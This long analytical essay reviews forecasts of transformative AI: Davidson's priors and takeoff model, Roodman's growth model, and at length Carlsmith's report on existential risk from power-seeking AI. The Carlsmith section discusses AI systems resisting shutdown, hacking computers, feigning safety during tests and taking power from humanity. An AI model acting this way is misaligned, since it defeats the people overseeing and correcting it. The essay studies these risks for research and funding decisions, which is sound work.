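- Notable mathematical conjectures get solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. He had the best data for this class and thought it the least relevant.

He called all these arguments fairly weak, and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 with 1/300 in the middle.

Calendar years are also a crude measure of effort. When Davidson counted each 1% increase in the total research done so far as a trial, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%, because AI research was growing faster than research in general. When he instead counted each 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system, the estimate rose to 15%. He gave the three versions equal initial weight, set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and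 lowered the weight of versions that had given AGI a higher chance of arriving by 2020. His combined estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with low and high cases of 1% and 18% for 2036.

Davidson's 8% estimate depends partly on the other reports. The version that counts computation uses Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation, along with Cotra's estimates of evolution's computation and the future price of chips. Davidson also wrote that he sometimes used his sense of a reasonable final answer to constrain the inputs. That is sensible when so much is uncertain, but it means the 8% partly reflects his own judgment of what the answer should be.

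The framework has proved a poor guide to the near future. It leaves out how close AI systems are to AGI, and in 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term probabilities too high. When he recalculated the 8% estimate on the assumption that AGI would not arrive before 2025, it fell to 4.6%. AGI didn't arrive by 2025, so someone who followed the central case mechanically would have cut their estimate almost in half while language models went from GPT-3 to doing a day's skilled work. Faster growth in computation would offset only part of this. Davidson's central case had the largest training run costing $1 billion in 2036, a level that companies reached about a decade early, but even $100 billion would have raised the computation-based estimate only from 15% to 20%.

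### World output since 10,000 BCE

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) studied gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. In 1990 dollars, his series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on about $400 each) and ends at $74 trillion in 2019. The early numbers are educated guesses, but across the whole series, the economy clearly tended to grow faster as it got larger.

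If growth keeps speeding up as output rises, each doubling of output takes less time than the last, and output becomes infinite in a finite number of years. If the growth rate g is proportional to output raised to some power B, this takes 1/(B × g) years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, found that growth had historically sped up by about 40% each time output doubled. That makes B roughly 0.5 and the time remaining roughly 2/g, or about 29 years if output is growing at 7% a year.

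Roodman used a small example to show why an economy might behave like this. Suppose output depends on labour, capital, skills and technology, starting with one unit of each. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Twice as many workers, machines and skills produce twice as much, and better technology doubles that again, so output rises from 1 to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and multiplies output by nine, to 36. Growth accelerates because of technology, since everyone can use the same idea at once without using it up. The standard growth models from the 1950s don't produce this acceleration because they assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the size of the economy.

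To reflect the unevenness of history, Roodman added random shocks and ran the fitted model thousands of times. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. In simulations starting from 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He called the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he had seen, but suggested that this distinction was worth little.

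The model fits worst in the period that matters most for a forecast. Growth was faster in the nineteenth century than the model predicts, and has been slower and steadier since 1990. Davidson found that the model's median estimate for growth in 2019 was 7.1%, when the world economy was growing at about 3%. By the rule of thumb above, starting from 3% instead of 7% moves the date when the model reaches infinity from the late 2040s to the 2080s. Davidson built a variant that started from the actual growth rate and gave recent centuries more weight. Its median date for growth of 30% a year was 2093, but it still gave a 10% chance of such growth by 2036. He said he didn't take the precise numbers seriously at all.

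Roodman didn't believe in infinite output either. He recalled that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had extended a similar curve for population in 1960 and jokingly predicted an infinite number of people on Friday 13 November 2026. World population growth peaked eight years after they wrote and has since fallen by half. Roodman read the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could veer sharply up or down. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He thought AI was the most plausible route to another explosion if the long-run pattern did continue. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) keeps the median of 2047 and draws much the same lesson about instability. It adds that accelerating growth is easier to explain with economic theory than constant growth.

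Davidson's objection to the model shows why its date of 2047 isn't independent support for Cotra's median of about 2050. Growth accelerates in the model because more output supports more people, who have more ideas, which raise output further. Since about 1880, people in rich countries have had fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer brings extra people. The model's forecast therefore applies only if something else restores this loop. Advanced AI might do that, but then the forecast assumes the arrival of the technology whose date Open Philanthropy wanted to know.

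### Does economics rule out explosive growth?

Davidson's growth report had the more limited purpose of checking whether economists had good grounds for expecting growth of roughly 3% a year all century, and not "explosive" growth of 30%. If they did, Cotra's forecast had to be wrong, regardless of any assumptions about the brain and computer hardware.

His case for taking such growth seriously starts with the possibility that AI could restore the broken loop. If AI systems could do people's work, including research, extra output could pay for extra AI workers just as it once fed extra people. Ideas would again produce more workers, who would produce more ideas. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, illustrates the point with laptops. The first billion make people more productive, but after ten billion there is nobody left to use the next one. If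 machines can use the laptops too, that limit goes away. When he added the assumption that AI can do people's work to standard models of modern growth, they typically produced explosive growth.

Most economists who forecast growth do not expect explosive growth. In the survey Davidson relied on, the average forecast was that world income per person would grow 2.1% a year to 2100, and every respondent thought it at least 90% likely that growth would stay below 6%. Davidson pointed out that respondents saw only twentieth-century data and weren't asked about extreme outcomes, but he still considered their scepticism the most compelling evidence for the conventional view.

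Other objections concern the mechanism. Researchers have needed ever more effort to keep technology improving at the same rate. Davidson answered that the models already include this and still produce explosive growth, because the number of AI researchers would grow so fast. He had more trouble with the objection that bottlenecks could limit growth. One essential task that resists automation can hold back the whole economy, however productive the rest of it becomes, and mining, physical experiments and regulation might be impossible to speed up tenfold. He replied that China's economy grew by almost 10% a year for four decades, that some businesses grow by 30%, and that bacteria multiply far faster. None of these examples is strong evidence about a whole economy at the technological frontier, which cannot grow by catching up with others. Davidson put the chance that a bottleneck would prevent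 30% growth below 50%, but admitted that he had spent very little time on this question, on which much of his conclusion depends.

He gave sufficiently advanced AI more than a 30% chance of arriving in time, and explosive growth more than a one-in-three chance if it did. Multiplying these lower bounds gave a probability of more than 10% for explosive growth by 2100. His central estimate was about 25%, though he called it unstable. He put the chance of stagnation at about 40%, because slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers. In that case, the world economy would be doubling only every 50 years or so by 2100.

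### What was left of the 10% estimate

These reports made Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least 10% by 2036 easier to defend and gave little reason to change it. Davidson's 8% is slightly lower, but AGI as he defines it is harder to build than AI that transforms the economy, so the two estimates roughly agree. His range of 1% to 18% is wide enough to include almost any serious estimate.

The reports disagree much more about the rest of the century. Davidson's prior gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, while Cotra gave a roughly 80% chance of transformative AI by then. A funder who relied on the prior alone would have expected no AGI this century. But Open Philanthropy's case for giving AI priority needed only a modest chance within a couple of decades, and the two methods' estimates of that chance were within a factor of two.

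The economist William Nordhaus had searched economic data for signs that explosive growth was approaching and found none. Davidson accepted this as a reason to doubt that such growth would begin within about 20 years. Under Cotra's definition, this is evidence against transformative AI by 2036. It is weaker evidence under Karnofsky's looser definition, because AI able to replace scientists could exist for some years before its effects appeared in economic output.

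Open Philanthropy's own descriptions of the reports fit a defensive role. Karnofsky counted the priors report among the investigations into whether transformative AI was likely soon, but listed Roodman's report separately, as work that "may help inform future funding priorities". A year later, in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger placed the growth report among the worldview investigations too. According to Open Philanthropy's 2024 guide to its staff's writings, Karnofsky discussed Davidson's prior on his blog in a piece about the burden of proof.

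## The report on existential risk from power-seeking AI

A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive does not by itself justify funding safety research, since the AI might do what people want. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated a probability of about 5% that by 2070 AI systems will have permanently taken power from humanity and ruined its future. A year later he raised the estimate to more than 10%. He wrote the report for the worldview investigations programme, but in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* he described its views as personal, rough and unstable.

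### The system and the failure

Carlsmith limited the report to one kind of AI system, which he called APS, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". An APS system has three properties:

- It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
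- Its model is good enough to work out what would follow from gaining or losing power, for example if people tried to switch it off.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, doesn't meet the standard because, although it makes plans, its model of the world covers only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't meet it either, unless it writes the plan to achieve some objective of its own. The standard is lower than human-level AI, and Carlsmith admitted that it includes some systems too weak to threaten anyone.

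Carlsmith also limited the report to one kind of failure. He called AI behaviour *misaligned* when it departs from what the designers intended because the system has the wrong objectives, rather than because it lacks skill. He compared this to the difference between an employee who steals from the company and one who gives a bad presentation. Most misaligned behaviour would do limited harm. A system that runs an electrical grid might, in certain storms, send power to only one of the two towns it serves, which would harm the other town but not threaten humanity. The danger starts if the system also hacks into other computers to do this better, or resists its operators' attempts to remove it. Carlsmith called this misaligned *power-seeking*, and it worried him more than other failures because the system would be working against the people trying to fix it.

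A system with odd objectives might seek power because power helps with almost any objective, an idea called *instrumental convergence*. Carlsmith's example was an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated players learned hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or finding, but they learned to take control of the boxes and ramps around them and lock them in place.

One objection is that many intelligent people have little desire for power. Carlsmith replied that this depends on how hard power is to get. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, and a very capable system might find many kinds of power as easy to get. Still, he named this step of his argument as one of the places where his concepts were most likely to mislead. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power-seeking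 theorems do not show*, later raised five problems with the mathematical results that other researchers had offered in support of this step.

### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith broke the path to catastrophe into six premises. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
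| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

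For the first premise he relied on the timelines work of Cotra, Davidson and Roodman, together with expert opinion and his own.

The second premise depends on how useful planning is. Running a company or a programme of experiments seems to require a system that understands its situation and chooses actions for their results. Carlsmith also counted indirect incentives. If people want tables and the cheapest ones are flammable, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if nobody wants a fire. He assigned 20% to the possibility that collections of narrow systems will do the work instead. People have often claimed that AI would need a certain ability to do a task because humans use that ability for it, and he thought such claims had a poor record.

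The third premise is closest to the research that Open Philanthropy was funding. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour they can measure, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives that result. Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any physically possible situation. But the premise concerns only the situations a system actually meets, and he was much less sure that preventing power-seeking in those would be so hard. Training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it, and ordinary testing should catch many problems before release. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be safe, but he called this "a fairly specific behavior" that only certain systems would have reason to adopt. Developers might also release a system despite doubts about it, because it was profitable or a competitor was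 about to release its own.

The fourth premise sets a threshold of a trillion dollars in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first, so damage on this scale would mean that people had failed to respond to them. Companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid such losses, but he still thought them more likely than not, given the earlier premises, because so many organisations would have these systems and the least careful would put pressure on the rest. He was pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change.

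The fifth premise is that an expensive disaster would escalate until humans lost control. Carlsmith didn't think this would happen automatically, though he thought a world that had suffered such a disaster would be in serious trouble.

Carlsmith spent little time on the sixth premise. He used "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation, even if it doesn't kill everyone. Someone could reject the premise if they expected the AI systems to have good values of their own. Carlsmith accepted that sharing power with AI might one day be right, but he wanted people to choose it rather than have it forced on them.

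The product is a lower bound, because AI could take power even if one of the premises were false. For instance, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. The figure also covers only the years to 2070. The risk if APS systems become feasible by then is about 8%, which is the product divided by the probability of the first premise.

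### How far the answer moves

Raising the six probabilities to 80%, 90%, 60%, 80%, 60% and 95% gives a product of 20%. None of them rises by more than 20 percentage points, and a reasonable person could assign any of these probabilities. Lowering the original probabilities by the same amounts gives 0.7%. Carlsmith ran a similar test with low and high values of his own and got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate ranged from 1% to 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

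He had two other doubts that none of the premises covered. The scenario seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and detailed visions of the future are usually wrong. He also suspected that the people he discussed it with most, friends and colleagues who already worried about AI, had influenced his judgment. The first doubt is a reason for a lower figure, and the second probably is too.

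In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report putting his estimate above 10%, without explaining why. His earlier exchange with Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests a possible reason. Soares had argued that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would usually be able to go on to disempower humanity. Carlsmith replied in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) that he had been thinking about revising the fifth premise to reflect a closer link with the fourth. But that revision alone would bring the overall estimate to 10% only if it raised the probability of the fifth premise from 40% to about 78%.

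Anyone who considers the first two premises settled, because APS systems are clearly coming and companies clearly want them, can also reach this figure by multiplying Carlsmith's other four probabilities, which gives 9.9%. So a reader who has changed their mind since 2021 only about the pace of AI, and not about its dangers, should now put the risk at about 10%.

Some of Carlsmith's colleagues put the risk higher. Open Philanthropy's 2024 guide to its staff's writings includes a 2022 argument by Cotra that an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race to train the most powerful systems they can by the most straightforward method. Her estimate is conditional on that race, so it isn't directly comparable with his.

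### The multiple stage fallacy

The most common criticism of the report concerns its structure. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky called the report a "blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy". Someone who commits this fallacy divides an event into many steps, gives each step a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a small probability that depends more on the number of steps than on the evidence.

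Yudkowsky had introduced the term while discussing a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, he gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each, and so at most a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

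Silver went wrong by judging the later stages as if Trump were still the candidate he had been in August 2015. A candidate who has won four rounds is probably stronger than anyone had thought, and so more likely to win the fifth. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's main point, that the later probabilities must assume every earlier stage succeeded.

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. If those conditional probabilities are right, their product is exactly the probability that all the premises are true, however many there are. The fallacy charge therefore has to be an objection to his numbers, not his method. Either he failed to imagine the earlier premises coming true, or some of his premises aren't necessary for catastrophe.

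Soares made the first of these claims, arguing that people like to seem reasonably uncertain, so their answers drift towards 50% and a forecast with n steps drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ. Six steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of the two, so Soares suspected that the forecast's structure had produced it. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* pointed out that even ten extra conditions at 99% each, such as the universe not suddenly ending, take about 10% off any estimate.

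Carlsmith had anticipated the concern that splitting the argument into many steps lowered his estimate. In an appendix, he cut the argument to three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones (35%), and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%, though halving the number of steps should have raised it if that number had been driving the result. But he wrote the short version after the long one and tried to make them agree, which weakens this evidence.

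The appendix also restated the argument in positive terms, as a list of ways things could turn out fine, and arrived at a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares objected that this was the same calculation in another form. Humanity survives in Carlsmith's version if any one premise fails, and Soares argued that a long list of ways to survive will always look reassuring. He proposed a list of things that must all go right: at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). That gives a 22.5% chance of survival. He didn't endorse these numbers and meant only to show that a pessimist can also frame the argument to favor their conclusion.

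Carlsmith's answer to this was better. Some arguments do have many parts. For a person to win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them, three separate things must happen, and multiplying their probabilities is not a fallacy. One has to work out how many separate conditions a claim contains. Catastrophe from AI requires at least that the AI exists, that it is hard to make safe and that people fail to stop it, and a person can be unsure of each for different reasons. Survival does not obviously require all three of Soares's conditions, since a short preparation time might be enough if the problem turned out to be easy.

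Counting routes to an event instead of steps has the opposite bias to the one Yudkowsky complained about. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how someone can list many alternative ways for an event to happen, slightly overestimate the probability of each, and so overestimate the total. Ten independent routes at 5% each make an event 40% likely, and at 10% each they make it 65% likely.

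A few of the people involved gave both a product and a second estimate, which shows how large the effect is. Soares got 77% with three premises and 69% with six, and he took the drop as a sign that he too was underestimating the later conditional probabilities. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, partly because he suspected the same bias. These differences are worth correcting for, but they are much smaller than the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%, which is too large to explain by how the premises were arranged and reflects disagreement about the premises themselves.

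The charge mostly fails, except on the fifth premise. The probability for that premise assumes a world where AI systems have already sought power, defeated whatever precautions people took and done a trillion dollars of damage. The pessimists would by then have been right four times, a position similar to Trump's in March 2016. Carlsmith's 40% looks low given that, and he conceded some of this to Soares. Raising it to 60% would bring the total to under 8%.

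### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy solicited reviews of the draft, and Carlsmith published twelve of them with the reviewers' probabilities. Most reviewers were philosophers, AI researchers or forecasters.

| Reviewer | Catastrophe by 2070 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | over 77% | AI comes sooner; institutions respond badly |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | AI comes much sooner; there may be no useful warnings |
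| Eli Lifland | 30% | Making AI safe is harder; failures are harder to contain |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | Safety is harder, but aligned AI systems could balance misaligned ones |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | Biased decisions make unsafe deployment more likely |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | Large failures are easier to avoid |
| David Wallace | 2% | AI comes much later |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Early warnings prevent large failures |
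| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | AI comes later; people can correct mistakes |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | Training AI not to seek power may be easy |
| Anonymous computer scientist | under 0.001% | Total loss of power is extremely unlikely |
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | The case for power-seeking is weak |

The median is about 3%, so Carlsmith was not an outlier among the people his employer consulted. But the highest estimate is nearly four million times the lowest, so the median depends more on who was consulted than on the actual risk from AI.

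Similar totals can also hide different views. Wallace's 2% looks more relaxed than Carlsmith's 5%, but he gave only a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. His other numbers imply a 17% chance of catastrophe if they are, about twice Carlsmith's figure. A funder who accepted Wallace's view of the danger and Carlsmith's view of the timing would put the risk at about 11%. (Wallace gave no number for the sixth premise, so this treats it as certain.)

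The exchange with Soares comes closest to the underlying disagreement, which is over how much opportunity people will have to learn from mistakes. Soares expected AI abilities to jump, so that a system might go from harmless to unstoppable with little in between, leaving few trillion-dollar accidents to learn from. If one did happen, he expected people to learn little from it, as he thought they had from the coronavirus pandemic, which cost $10 trillion but did not lead the world to ban risky research on viruses. He compared the hope that alignment would be easy to a programmer's hope that their code has no bugs.

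Carlsmith expected years of work with systems advanced enough to reveal the real problem, during which companies would try them in limited settings and withdraw them when they misbehaved. He found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but noted that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, much smaller disasters, had produced a strong backlash against nuclear power. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone brought it under control, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might change minds, but thought there was unlikely to be an AI that could kill 50 million people but not everyone.

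### The superforecasters

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, commissioned a larger review of the report by superforecasters. Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. Good Judgment, the company that organised the work, gave the superforecasters nearly the same survey that the earlier reviewers had answered, plus a question about the multiple stage fallacy. Carlsmith (2023) describes the procedure in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The forecasters, some of them experts in AI, first answered alone. They then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another and revise their answers, and other forecasters added answers of their own. The final figures are medians from May 2023.

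| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters found the first half of the argument more convincing than Carlsmith did, but their first four medians multiply to a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, not far below his 14%. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what happens after such a disaster. Carlsmith gave it a 40% chance of growing into a total loss of human control, while the superforecasters gave it 5%.

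Their six medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. The multiple stage fallacy might explain some of this gap, but a group's median estimates for each step need not multiply to its median overall estimate, so the gap is weak evidence of the fallacy. On a separate question with a longer horizon, they gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070.

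Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response. The written arguments hadn't moved him, and he doubted that skill at short-term forecasting carried over to questions about 2070. He also regarded the sixth premise as largely a matter of ethics, on which he saw little reason to defer to forecasters. These are fair points, though any forecaster who disagrees with a group could make similar ones. Superforecasters had badly underestimated AI spending in the 2022 tournament, which is a good reason to distrust their sense of AI's pace. But on this survey they gave feasibility a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Their overall estimate was low because they were confident that people would contain a disaster, which nobody has yet been able to test.

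### What 5% or 10% means for a funder

Carlsmith did not consider which projects could reduce the risk or how they compared with work on other problems. A funder needs to know both before making a grant based on his 5% estimate.

Suppose a hypothetical $10 million grant removes one ten-thousandth of the risk, and that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today. Future generations are not counted. At a 5% risk, the grant lowers everyone's chance of dying by 5 in a million, which saves 40,000 lives on average, at $250 each. At 10% the cost per life is $125, and at the superforecasters' 1% it is $1,250. The best charities in global health save a life for several thousand dollars, so the grant compares well with them on all three estimates. On Thorstad's figure, it would cost more than $60 million per life, which is too much to justify making the grant.

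The one ten-thousandth is the least certain number in this example, because nobody knows how much a given research grant reduces the risk. A guess could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. If the grant were a hundred times less effective, it would cost $25,000 per life at a 5% risk and $12,500 at 10%, and a funder comparing it with global health would reject it at either risk. The difference between 5% and 10% changes the decision only for grants already close to the funder's cut-off.

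The difference matters even less when a funder is choosing between two AI safety grants. Both help only if AI turns out to be dangerous, so doubling the probability of danger doubles the value of each and doesn't change their ranking. A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, made a related point in a reply to Yudkowsky's 2025 post. The researcher argued that grantmakers would nearly always plan for risks above 10% anyway, because their work can change most in worlds where the danger is high.

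The size of the whole budget is more sensitive to the risk. If a funder starts with the best projects and continues until the next one falls below the cut-off, doubling the risk lifts more projects above it. The right budget also doubles under the common assumption that each doubling of spending buys the same additional reduction in risk. That requires enough competent people looking for money, which Karnofsky had doubted in 2016.

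Risk estimates also affect the choice between types of work when the work itself has downsides. If AI turns out to be safe, technical safety research will have done little harm, but a campaign that delayed AI by ten years would have deprived people of ten years of better medicine and faster growth. Someone who puts the risk at 77% might readily accept that loss, while someone who puts it at 5% would have to think much harder about it.

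## The compute-centric report on how fast AI takes over work

Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about how much time people would get to learn from the failures of moderately capable AI before AI became capable enough to take over. Tom Davidson tried to estimate that period in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His median estimate was three years between AI that could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work and AI that could do all of it, a period that people who study AI risk call *takeoff*.

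The report also accounted for how AI might help with AI research, which Cotra's forecast had left out. Including that help and faster growth in spending moved the median date for AI that can do all cognitive work from 2053 to 2043.

In the full-length version, *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson listed reasons to care about the speed of takeoff, several of which matter to a funder. Safety research is probably most useful on systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous, and a fast takeoff leaves little time for that research. A fast takeoff also leaves less time for clear warnings and makes it more likely that one company or country gets far ahead of the rest.

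### Measuring takeoff

Davidson defined a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at the leak and deciding how to fix it, but not turning the wrench. Davidson weighted each task by what people earned doing it in 2020.

In his terms, AI can "readily" perform a task if using it would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes to their work within a year. For AI to "automate" the task, there must also be enough computers to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does it. AGI in this report means AI that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks.

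The starting point of 20% is fairly arbitrary. Davidson thought 5% was too low, because a single success such as self-driving cars might account for it. He thought 50% was too high, because AI might already be transforming the world by then. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of that goes to workers, so AI that could automate a fifth of their tasks could add about $10 trillion a year.

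These forecasts concern what AI could do, and actual use might lag well behind. In his post announcing the draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that AI would take roughly ten years to go from performing 20% of economic tasks in practice to performing more than 95%, provided that it does what people want. Workers would resist, regulators would be cautious, and new technologies usually take decades to affect growth. He also saw a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity while still adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy outside AI research. A funder who waited for economic statistics to show that AI was powerful might therefore wait too long.

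### How wide is the gap?

Like Cotra, Davidson measured how hard an AI system is to develop by the effective compute needed to train it. His central guess was that AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms and that AI able to do 20% of tasks would take 10³². He called the ratio between them the *effective FLOP gap*. The gap is four orders of magnitude with these guesses, but he considered anything from one to eight plausible.

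| Evidence | Reasoning | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and two more improvements of that size might cross the gap | about 5 |
| Brain size | People with 10% larger brains average about 5 more IQ points, so a tenfold increase might add 120 points; a model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training | about 2 |
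| Training horizons | A fifth of tasks might need only seconds-long pieces of experience in training, and the rest might need months-long ones | more than 5 |
| Workplaces | Automating part of a job means reorganising it, so AI that can easily do part may almost be able to do the whole | fewer |

Davidson called this evidence weak and the extrapolation from brain size heroic. The gap is the distance between the easiest valuable tasks for AI and the hardest. An outside reviewer of the draft, whose answers appear in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, made the more basic objection that brain size shows how people differ on a general scale of ability, while AI is already superhuman at some tasks and useless at others. The reviewer also thought that several of Davidson's estimates were really lower limits, and that one should take the largest of several lower limits instead of averaging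 them.

This criticism seems right, and it implies a wider gap, a slower takeoff and, less obviously, an earlier date for AGI. If AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP and the gap is six orders of magnitude instead of four, AI can do a fifth of all tasks at 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 10³². It then reaches that level and starts speeding up research years sooner. When Davidson varied the gap while holding AGI's requirement fixed, narrowing it enough to shorten takeoff by two years delayed AGI by about three years.

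### How automation speeds up research

The effective compute in the largest training run, E, is a product of three quantities:

E = S × H × D

S is the quality of software, meaning how efficiently algorithms use computation. H is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and D is the number of dollars that go into the run. Because the three multiply, their growth rates add:

g(E) = g(S) + g(H) + g(D)

The length of takeoff is then roughly the size of the gap divided by the average speed of crossing it, both measured in orders of magnitude.

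Davidson estimated how much progress research spending had produced, whereas Cotra had extended past trends in software and hardware. Each doubling of cumulative hardware research had come with about five doublings of H, and each doubling of cumulative software research with about 1.25 doublings of S. Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks, and that research budgets would grow faster after that. Without help from AI, S would double about every 2.2 years and H about every three years at first. World spending on AI computation would also double about every three years, and for a while the largest training run could take a growing share of the world's chips.

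The model covers automation with a formula that economists use for production from many different tasks. In its simplest form it is

Y = [x(C/x)^ρ + (1 − x)(L/(1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, x is the share of tasks that AI has automated, C is the amount of AI labour and L is the amount of human labour. The parameter ρ measures how well plentiful work on one task makes up for scarce work on another. When ρ is negative, the tasks with scarce labour limit total output.

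If AI takes over half the tasks, people can move to the other half and put twice as much work into each. If AI does only as much work on each of its tasks as people now do on each of theirs, output doubles. If there are far more AI workers than people, output rises further, but the tasks left to people limit the increase. When AI takes over a fraction x of tasks, output rises by a factor of between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ). Davidson's best guess for ρ was −0.5, which makes the exponent in the upper limit 3.

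| Share of tasks automated | Smallest increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 2-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 64-fold |

According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model has three functions of this kind, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each also includes capital, such as machinery, that neither people nor AI can replace. The simulation repeats the following steps:

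1. It multiplies S, H and D to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. It works out from this what share of tasks AI can now automate.
3. It calculates the resulting output of goods and of both kinds of research.
4. Better algorithms, better chips and a richer economy then allow a larger training run, and the cycle starts again.

### Crossing four orders of magnitude

If effective compute grows by a constant half an order of magnitude a year, it takes eight years to cross a gap of four orders of magnitude. Suppose instead that the share of tasks AI can do, x, rises evenly from 20% to 100% across the gap, and that automation speeds up the growth of effective compute by the smallest factor, 1/(1 − x).

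| Order of magnitude | Average share automated | Speed-up | Growth per year (orders of magnitude) | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Second | 50% | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Third | 70% | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 90% | 10 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

The crossing now takes 3.2 years. The first order of magnitude takes nearly half of that time, and the last, in which AI goes from doing 80% of tasks to doing all of them, takes about ten weeks. Progress is continuous throughout, but Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* that a mountain can have a gradual slope and still be terrifying to ski down.

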